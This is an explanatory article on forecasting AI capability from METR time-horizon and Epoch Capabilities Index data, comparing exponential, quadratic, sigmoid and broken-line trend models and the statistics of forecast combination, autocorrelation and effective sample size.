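# Combining competing forecasts of AI capability from a short, autocorrelated record

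## What is being forecast, and which models compete to forecast it?

Forecasters of AI capability take the scores and release dates of past systems and extend the pattern to future dates. They usually keep only the frontier series, the best score reached so far, which gains an entry each time a new AI system beats the old best. Some researchers extend this series by fitting a curve to the dates (a trend model). Others predict the score from the amount of computation that developers use in training (a compute-scaling model). Because researchers fit these models to the same record, the models mostly give similar results for the past, but their forecasts of when AI will reach a given level can differ by years. A forecaster can choose one model or take a weighted average of several, but the record available for estimating the weights contains only about a dozen frontier releases.

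### Two ways of measuring the frontier

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses AI risk, produces the better-known series. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another counts as a 56-minute task; speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics processors counts as eight hours. An AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task of length h:

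p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln H − ln h)))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When h equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR also estimates the task length at which p is 80%, which Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly one fifth of H. The time horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

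*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is a 180-fold rise in three years, and on a linear axis the values before 2025 would all sit near zero. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of the time horizon, so that a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

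The top of the series is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. METR had too few hard tasks to bound the estimate from above. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on just 5 of those. It now marks any value above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, dated 20 November 2026, covers abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds some capabilities still on an exponential path, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on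 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. AI models did worse on work that called for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful. A forecast of the time horizon therefore applies to work that someone can check, and extending it to other work requires a further assumption.

Equal multiples of task time may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises nearly in proportion to the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and o1 are near the two ends of the flat range, so some of the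 rapid rise between them may come from the time scale used to measure it. This affects any judgment about whether the trend is straight or bending.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the second series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to get round a different difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, typically goes from too hard to too easy within one to three years, so no single one spans the record. Epoch stitches many together by supposing that the score of an AI model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

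score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

with α for how widely the questions in that benchmark range in difficulty. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Given enough overlap, in which the same AI models sit several benchmarks, a computer can solve for every C, D and α at once. Epoch's description of the index reports 1,123 evaluations of 147 AI models on 39 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. GPT-4 stood at 125.7 at its release and GPT-5 at 150.0 in August 2025, and later models have gone higher.

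*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out this method, found that the frontier rose in a straight line, by 0.55 of the paper's original units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). It found this trend even though the method uses no information about dates or computation. It also found that capability on this scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon well (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Steady growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals, every four to five months by the paper's conversion. The same families of curve can be fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon and to the raw index.

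### The competing models

Let H(t) be the time horizon at date t, in years, and y(t) = log₂ H(t), so that y rises by one with each doubling. The plainest trend model is linear in the logarithm:

y(t) = a + t/d

where d is the doubling time, the same for ever. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months over 2019–2025 and extrapolated to tasks of one working month (167 hours) some time between late 2028 and early 2031. The choice of d does a great deal. From 12 hours in February 2026 it takes 3.8 doublings to reach 167 hours: until spring 2028 at seven months each, until spring 2027 at four.

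Other trend models let the doubling time shrink. The quadratic

y(t) = a + bt + ct², with c > 0

has a doubling time of 1/(b + 2ct) at date t. A power law, y(t) = a + bt^k with k above 1, behaves similarly. The hyperbola H(t) = A/(T − t)^k is more drastic: each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, and the time horizon becomes infinite at the finite date T. People who expect AI to speed up AI research tend to like this family, because faster research would shorten each successive doubling.

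A saturating model has a ceiling L:

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where r is the early growth rate and m the date at which H reaches half of L. Well before m this is almost exactly an exponential. METR declines to fit it, on the grounds that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that, with only the left side of the curve in hand, tiny changes in the data move the ceiling enormously. The second reason is a good one for not trusting any particular value of L, but it gives no assurance that a ceiling is far away.

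A piecewise model joins two straight lines at a break date τ, with slope b₁ before and b₂ after:

y(t) = a + b₁t up to τ, and y(t) = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ) from then on

A structural-break model assumes a lasting change in whatever produces the data. Some evidence suggests such a change. Poleg, who charts the frontier from METR's results file, gives METR's fitted doubling time as 188 days over the whole record and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on METR's January figures, estimates about three and a half months from the most recent AI models alone. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks (a different index from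 Epoch's) as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the break is only a return to normal.

Compute-scaling models drop the calendar. With C(t) now standing for the computation used in training,

y = a + b log₂ C(t)

and the forecaster needs a separate forecast of C. If training computation itself doubles at a steady pace, this reduces to a straight line in time, and no amount of past data from such a period can distinguish it from the first model. The two part company when spending on computation slows down or speeds up. Kwa and colleagues name Owen, and Pimpale and colleagues, as having forecast benchmark scores from computation and other inputs. The Anthropic episode is awkward for the simple version. METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the speed-up and attributed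 about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, so a model with a fixed b would have missed it. METR's 80% is itself very uncertain, though, and as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

A year of data can do little to distinguish two of these models. For example, suppose the time horizon starts at one hour. Under the constant model, it doubles every four months, so y = 3t. Under the quadratic model, y = 2.5t + 0.5t², and the doubling time shrinks from 4.8 months at the start to 3.4 months after one year and 2.2 months after three.

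| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 128 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 4,096 hours |

The two forecasts never differ by more than about 8% during the first year, which is too little for any measurement METR makes to detect. After three years, one forecast is three months of human work and the other is two years. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to carry through the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

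### What counts as a good forecast

For scoring, a forecast is a statement made on one date about the value of the series on a later one. Its lead time is the time between the last observation and that later date. Ho and colleagues extended their straight line by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide, but it doesn't include uncertainty about whether the straight line is the right model. They call the forecast naive because it doesn't account for whatever drives the trend.

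A predictive distribution goes further than an interval and gives a probability to every possible outcome. Forecasters grade it with the log score, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to what then happened:

S = ln p(y)

Higher scores are better. A forecast that spreads its probability thinly gets a mediocre score whatever happens, while a confident forecast scores well if right and very badly if wrong, because the logarithm falls without limit as the density approaches zero. Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. The competing models must all forecast the same quantity in the same units, because a density per hour can't be compared directly with a density per doubling.

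### Selecting one model or combining several

Selection gives all the weight to the model with the best record. But when two models fit as closely as those in the table, measurement noise determines which one has the better record. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of work, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) list uncertainty in the data, in the parameters and in the choice of model as things that can mislead a forecaster who selects a single model. A combination averages the forecasts of several models.

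The two forecasts for month 24 are 6 and 7 on the scale of doublings, so their average is 6.5. If the true value is 97 hours, or 6.6, the constant model is 0.6 too low and the other is 0.4 too high, while the average is only 0.1 too low and beats both. If the true value is 181 hours, or 7.5, the two forecasts are too low by 1.5 and 0.5, and the average is too low by 1.0, which is better than one and worse than the other. In general, the squared error of the average equals the mean of the two squared errors minus the square of half the gap between the forecasts. The average's squared error is therefore never larger than that mean, and the average beats both forecasts when the true value falls in the middle half of the gap.

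Combining whole distributions helps in a different way. The simplest linear pool mixes two distributions half and half, giving each outcome the average of their densities, so it cannot outscore the better forecast on any single outcome but can outscore both over several. If one forecast gives densities of 0.8 and then 0.1 to two successive outcomes, and the other gives 0.1 and then 0.8, each has a total log score of −2.53. The mixture gives 0.45 both times and totals −1.60.

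Averaging forecasts cancels more error when their errors are less correlated. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance, and their errors have correlation ρ, the average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5% when ρ is 0.9. Wang and colleagues warn that forecasts rarely err on opposite sides of the truth in practice, because forecasters usually train similar methods on overlapping information. This describes the trend models here fairly well, so a fourth curve fitted to the same dates adds little. A compute-scaling model probably adds more because it uses a second source of information.

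Ideally a forecaster would weight each forecasting model by the size of its errors and their correlation with the other models' errors, estimating both from past forecasts. But only ten of the scores Epoch lists for releases up to September 2025 set a new record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. The straight line, quadratic, logistic, broken line and compute model have fourteen parameters between them, not counting the weights. The ten records also provide fewer than ten independent observations, because each frontier model closely resembles the one before it.

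## Can the record so far tell the competing models apart?

The direct way to choose among the curves is to fit each one to the same results and compare the fits. Two attempts published in early 2026 reached different conclusions. A LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reported that four curves fit METR's data equally well. A University of Pennsylvania preprint reported a far closer fit from a curve that levels off than from METR's exponential. METR has since measured AI models whose results test the preprint's claim.

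### Four curves fitted to the same tasks

The author of the LessWrong post worked from results on individual tasks, because the published time horizons are themselves estimates. The method is an item response model, a staple of educational testing since the 1960s. Suppose 200 students sit an exam of 50 questions. Counting correct answers would treat an easy question and a hard one alike, so the model estimates an ability for every student, and for every question a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. The probability of success follows the ECI's formula, with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks: C is the AI model's ability, D the task's difficulty and α its discrimination. Two more equations connect the formula to human time and to the calendar:

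D = d₀ + κ ln h + e

C = f(t) + u

In the first equation, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the task's length h, and e is how much harder or easier the task is than others of that length. In the second, f is the trend at release date t, and u allows for differences in ability between AI models released on the same day. Only f differs between the candidate curves.

METR's standard method doesn't include e, so it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The reanalysis suggests that their difficulty varies so much that a task one standard deviation harder than its length implies is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

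The author tried four shapes for f: a straight line with two parameters, a quadratic and a power law with three each, and a saturating curve with four. One measure of fit was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. All four curves scored 0.067.

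The other measure was a leave-one-out log score, which estimates the log score each result would have received from a fit made without it, and adds these up. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points, which at face value is a probability ratio of about 400 to 1. But METR's January data cover 14 AI models on 228 tasks, so the difference is only about 0.002 per combination of AI model and task. Leaving out one result also tests the trend very little, because the same AI model's other results stay in the fit.

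The curves' forecasts differ much more than their scores do. These are the mean dates at which each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of one working month and of 125 working years, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that hold 95% of the probability under that curve). The 125-year threshold comes from AI Futures, a forecasting group that associates it with an automated coder.

| Trend model | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
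|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic are 10 months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at the 125-year threshold. The second threshold is 10.6 doublings above the first. On the straight line each doubling takes 4.3 months (credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), so getting from the first to the second takes 45 months, compared with 25 on the quadratic. The saturating curve usually levels off before either threshold, so any mixture that includes it has to give some probability to never reaching them.

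These intervals are too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the fit treats METR's human completion times as exact. They also leave out differences between data sets. *BRIDGE* (2026) applied a similar item response model to several benchmarks, used it to infer human completion times from AI results alone, and found a doubling time of about 6 months. At that pace the same 10.6 doublings take 63 months, or 18 months longer, even though the curve has the same shape.

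### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown chosen before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. When the data contain little information about an unknown, its updated distribution stays close to the prior. The author saw this with a fifth curve, similar to the hyperbola. After fitting, the distribution for the date at which the curve becomes infinite had hardly moved from its prior.

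The data did shift one estimate, the exponent of the power law, which can bend either way. The fit put it above 1, so within that family the record favours acceleration over slowing. I would not rely heavily on this, because coding assistants chose the priors and the author did not test how much the results depend on them.

The weights given to the curves matter more. The post considers someone who believes in acceleration and splits the weight evenly between the quadratic and the power law. Their mean date for AI having an 80% chance of succeeding at a randomly chosen 125-year task is about April 2031. Giving the straight line an equal third of the weight moves that date to about May 2032, and the fits provide no reason against doing so.

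### A dispute over the level of the curve

The post also claimed that METR overstates 80% time horizons by roughly a factor of ten, which drew more argument than the claim about shapes. An 80% time horizon can be defined for a task of average difficulty for its length, or for a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from February 2025, the reanalysis gave 21 minutes on the first definition and 0.8 minutes on the second, while METR's published figure was about 15 minutes.

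Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition, since it fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, including the hard ones. The post's author agreed that it was a mistake to describe METR's figure as the first kind. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model, which gave 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post's low figures came from pooling tasks that METR had timed with tasks whose length it had only estimated, which would make errors in the estimates look like real variation in difficulty.

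The 80% figure is therefore uncertain by far more than a factor of two, but this affects the dates less than it might seem. 21 minutes is 4.7 doublings above 0.8 minutes, or 20 months at 4.3 months per doubling, so the straight line's date for one-month tasks moves from February 2029 to October 2030. For 125-year tasks, the choice between the straight line and the quadratic moves the date by more than either definition does.

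### Adding the data back to 2019

Kwa also objected to the main finding because the post had used only METR's newer results, though METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the curves to fit the earlier years badly, and guessed that the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole range best.

There is good reason to expect this of the quadratic, because parameters that fit 2024 and 2025 can give absurd results for 2019. A parabola that curves upwards falls until it reaches its lowest point. The earlier example, y = 2.5t + 0.5t², reaches that point two and a half years before its starting date, so it implies that before then, older AI models were more capable than newer ones.

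The author refitted all four curves to the merged data. The leave-one-out scores now differed by only about 3 points, and the Brier score was 0.064, so the longer record did not distinguish between the curves on these measures. It contains only three AI models from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5). The trend also bends shortly before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and no single smooth curve follows that bend well. The author also doubted that the pre-2023 points should count for much in a forecast.

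That bend suggests a broken line, which the post's author had skipped because the fits took too long to run. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, fitted one in a reply to the post and added a layer for the error in human completion times. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. When he weighted the curves by predictive score, the broken line got 64% of the weight against the straight line. He called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fitted almost equally well.

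Other shapes are easy to add. Epoch AI's comparison of curves includes separate straight lines for reasoning models (AI models trained to work through a problem before answering) and for other models, and a curve that accelerates only with the logarithm of time, y = a + t(b + c ln t). It also includes a broken line, using a criterion that penalises the extra parameters. A forecaster who compares four curves has therefore already chosen to leave others out.

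### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

METR had set aside curves that level off because, in its fits, the inflection (the point where growth starts to slow) lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed this. They fitted a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve as the saturating model of the time horizon, to the 15 AI models that METR had marked as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted inflection was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

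The typical miss is about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for METR's line, but this comparison favours the sigmoid, which was fitted to minimise error in raw minutes. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, where a 20% miss counts the same for every AI model. In raw minutes, a 20% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as a 20% miss on GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. A 71-minute miss on one recent AI model would be enough to produce METR's whole error.

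The sigmoid also has three parameters, one more than the exponential, and the two curves coincide when the sigmoid's ceiling is distant enough. The best sigmoid therefore always fits the same points at least as well as the best exponential, by the same measure of error, whatever the true trend. An extra parameter is justified only if it improves predictions of data outside the fit, and often it doesn't. METR (2026) tested different ways of turning task results into time horizons by predicting families of tasks left out of the fit. A version with one slope shared by all AI models predicted them better than the standard version, which has a separate slope for each model.

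The preprint's results also show how much the fitting target matters. Ge and colleagues tried a two-part exponential, which multiplies a curve for basic ability by a curve for reasoning. With the reasoning part set to zero it is a plain exponential, so it should fit at least as well as METR's. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. They fitted it to successes and failures on tasks but scored it on minutes. These errors reflect the fitting procedure at least as much as the shape of the curve.

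Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair because it uses different measures of error, note that every figure is in-sample, and say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. That more modest claim agrees with the LessWrong reanalysis. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position*, keeps the stronger title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* and still puts the inflection in the past.

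### What happened after the fit

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, so the inflection date implies a plateau. On the task suite that Ge and colleagues used, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025). The curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

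METR had published a value of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite eleven days before the date on the preprint. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone could not refute the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the preprint, and METR measured it at 11 hours 59 minutes, 3.6 times the ceiling. METR later added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling.

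METR made these later measurements on its enlarged task suite, which had raised some models' scores, GPT-5's the most, by 55%. Marking Opus 4.6 down by that much still leaves its time horizon at more than twice the sigmoid's plateau. Dropping all publicly available tasks cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is also more than twice the plateau. Even the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the plateau, so that particular sigmoid was wrong within weeks.

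Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), and compared the preprint with older forecasts that kept predicting a levelling-off too early, such as official projections of solar power. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but proposes expecting a poorly understood trend to last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend changes within two.

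The rule is sensitive to the starting date, though, because it counts from the last change in the trend. If Korenblit's break in early 2024 was a real change, the trend was only a little over two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance of another change within two years was close to a half. The record does not settle whether that break was real, either.

The failed plateau forecast also does not rule out the preprint's two-part model, which puts the inflection for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflections grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and flattens only after the last inflection. Airspeed records, one of Alexander's examples, rose in a similar way through several generations of engine and then stopped. Even a long run of steady growth can end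 early if no new technique arrives, and a fit to past data can't show whether one will.

### Where the curves would separate

The record does rule out some curves. Over 2019–2025, METR's exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line in raw minutes, and no curve with a ceiling of three hours can fit the record now. But the exponential's R² of 0.98 is not evidence against a quadratic or a power law that fits the same points as closely.

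New measurements should help tell the competing models apart, but slowly, as Opus 4.6 shows. Extrapolating from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 with a constant doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 9 hours 20 minutes in February 2026. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, which looks like acceleration, but its figure for private tasks alone is 7 hours 11 minutes, which looks like slowing. METR traced most of the difference between its two figures to a handful of machine-learning research tasks and suspected that it was noise from small numbers. Other reasonable choices of success curve lower the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 35%.

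The gap between the curves will grow larger than errors of this size. The quadratic reaches one month of work (167 hours) in November 2027, when the straight line is at about 33 hours and needs another 10 months to reach one month of work. That fivefold difference is larger than METR's intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. But the longest task in the suite takes a person less than 30 hours, so the suite can't measure either value.

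## How many independent observations does the record contain?

The number of independent observations depends on what a forecaster wants to estimate. METR makes about 1,000 runs for each AI model it evaluates, so the 14 AI models it re-estimated in January 2026 produced roughly 14,000 passes and failures. Those results help place each AI model on METR's scale. Estimates of the trend's slope depend on the number of AI models, and only a dozen or so have set a new record. Estimates of the typical error of a one-year forecast depend on how many separate years the record covers, and the 44 months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026 include three. Weights for competing forecasts depend on how far each forecast missed, so the number of separate periods matters most for setting them.

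### What the task attempts add

Repeated attempts at a task mostly produce the same result. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passes half of its attempts at the mixed tasks. Differences between tasks then account for two thirds of the variance in its results, so two attempts at the same task have a correlation c of 2/3. The number of independent results that m attempts are worth is

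m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Six attempts are therefore worth about 1.4.

Tasks also resemble each other. According to METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, the suite has about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as 4. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and refits the time horizon each time. The interval therefore reflects the number of families as well as the number of attempts.

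Even 80 overstates the evidence for a frontier AI model, because its time horizon depends mostly on the tasks near the limit of its ability. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. It added that the topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. Four machine-learning research tasks explain most of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons with and without the public tasks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed between 0 and 50% of its attempts at those four tasks, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

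### Why frontier models are not separate draws

A frontier series is more likely to include a measurement that is too high than one that is too low. Suppose three AI models have the same true time horizon, and METR measures each with an independent error whose 95% range is a factor of two in either direction. On average, the best of the three results will be about 35% too high, which is nearly two months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Later AI models have to beat that inflated value to enter the record. AI models that attempt the same tasks share part of their error, so the real excess is probably smaller.

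Many of the entries are also closely related AI models. Between November 2025 and April 2026, METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its page, all from OpenAI's GPT-5 line. A developer usually carries training data and methods over from one release to the next, so these four are much weaker evidence about the trend than four models from unrelated projects. The same is true at the top of the ECI, where *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed two models whose version numbers indicate that they are updates of earlier ones.

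METR doesn't measure every release, either. It warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable AI models, and in the summer of 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a time horizon.

Adding the ECI to METR's series would not double the evidence, because both largely reflect the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that the two move together. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the ECI's rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 implies just under five doublings, and METR's 50% time horizon doubled about five and a half times between the same two models.

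### The effective sample size

Statisticians measure dependence over time by autocorrelation. Take the gap between each frontier AI model and the trend. The first-order autocorrelation, r, is the correlation between each gap and the one before it. It is 0 when one gap is no help in predicting the next, and close to 1 when the frontier stays above or below the trend for long stretches. If the dependence passes only from each observation to the next, observations k steps apart have a correlation of r^k. The variance of the average of n observations, each with variance σ², is then approximately

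(σ²/n)(1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

Independent observations would give σ²/n, so the effective sample size is

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

Twelve points with a lag-one autocorrelation of r = 0.6 are worth 12 × 0.4/1.6 = 3 independent ones, so the standard error of their average is twice what it would be if all twelve were independent. The formula assumes a long series, but the exact calculation for twelve points gives 3.6, which makes little practical difference. The formula also assumes even spacing, whereas METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, after much longer gaps earlier in the record.

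The number of independent observations matters when comparing two forecasting models. Suppose that over twelve releases the quadratic's log score is higher than the straight line's by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the twelve differences are independent, the standard error is 0.12 and the quadratic leads by 1.7 standard errors, which is some evidence in its favour. If they are worth only three independent observations, the standard error is 0.23 and the lead is less than one standard error, so it could easily be luck. Autocorrelation adds less uncertainty to the doubling time than to the average score. For the slope of a straight line through twelve evenly spaced points, r = 0.6 raises the standard error by about half.

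The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and a forecaster would have to estimate r from the same twelve points. Short series make r look too small. The usual estimate measures each point from the average of the series. When most of the points happen to lie above the true average, the series average rises with them, and a long run on one side looks like scatter on both sides. The bias is approximately

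−(1 + 3r)/n

which is −0.23 when r is 0.6 and n is 12. The typical estimate is therefore 0.37, and putting that into the formula gives an effective sample size of 5.6. The forecaster would think the standard error was about 1.5 times the independent figure when it was really twice as large.

Measuring the gaps from a fitted straight line makes the bias worse, because the line tilts to follow the runs. The bias is then about −(2 + 4r)/n, so the typical estimate of r is 0.23 and the twelve points seem equivalent to 7.5 independent ones.

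Solving the first bias formula for r gives a correction, (nr̂ + 1)/(n − 3), where r̂ is the estimate. This turns 0.37 back into 0.6, but the correction is right only on average. With twelve points, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.23. If r were higher than 0.6 by that much, the effective sample size would be 1.1 instead of 3, and if r were lower by that much, it would be 5.5. Three is a reasonable working figure, but a forecaster should be wary of any conclusion that holds with five independent observations and fails with two.

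### Forecasts that cover the same months

A forecaster can get more scores from the same record by forecasting every month, but one-year forecasts made in March and April share eleven months. If progress is unexpectedly fast in June, both will be too low. The table shows how much this overlap matters for a 44-month record, assuming that the unexpected part of each month's progress is independent across months.

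| Lead time | Monthly forecasts | Windows that don't overlap | Effective number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42 | 14 | 14.3 |
| 6 months | 39 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 12 months | 33 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 24 months | 21 | 1 | 1.4 |

At a lead time of one year, forecasting monthly instead of yearly produces eleven times as many scores but almost no extra information. These figures are also optimistic. Fast months probably come in runs, for example while developers adopt a new training method, which would lower the effective number of independent observations. The forecaster also needs some data to fit the curves before making the first forecast. Setting aside the first year for this leaves 32 months, enough for only two separate one-year windows.

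The record provides the most independent tests at short lead times, where the competing forecasts hardly differ. Fourteen separate three-month windows would do little to help distinguish the constant doubling time in the earlier example from the shrinking one. At two years, one forecast is twice the other, but the record contains little more than one independent test.

### Measurement errors that many AI models share

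Each time horizon is also an estimate, often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and according to METR's March 2026 note, the choice of tasks is the biggest source of that uncertainty. Errors that affect one AI model at a time scatter the points around the trend and average out as METR measures more models, but an error in the tasks affects every model that attempts them. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula for repeated attempts, twelve models are equivalent to 12/4.3, or about 2.8, independent measurements. Even an unlimited number of models measured on the same tasks would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

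Some of this error does not affect the trend. If METR overstated every task length by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. In its note on the limits of the measure, METR adds that comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models' performance is correlated. METR's choice to leave out people's failed attempts at tasks shifts all the time horizons in the same direction. ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%.

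Errors that change with task length do more damage because they change the trend's slope or add a bend. METR corrected one in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized β, the slope of the success curve, which made the fitted curves too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak AI models and raise those of strong ones, so the trend looked steeper than it was. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%, or about 1.4 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling, and had a smaller effect on earlier AI models.

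Noise in the task lengths probably causes a similar error that METR has not corrected. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest disproportionately include ones whose lengths were overestimated. The strongest AI models get most of their credit from these tasks, so their time horizons are probably too long.

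METR tried to estimate how much the noise in task lengths inflates time horizons by adding more noise, refitting the time horizons, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction equal to 2.8 months of progress at the same doubling time. Time horizons for AI models released before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The extrapolation is weak evidence about the size of the error, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. A simpler check, which capped task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent time horizons by only 10–15%.

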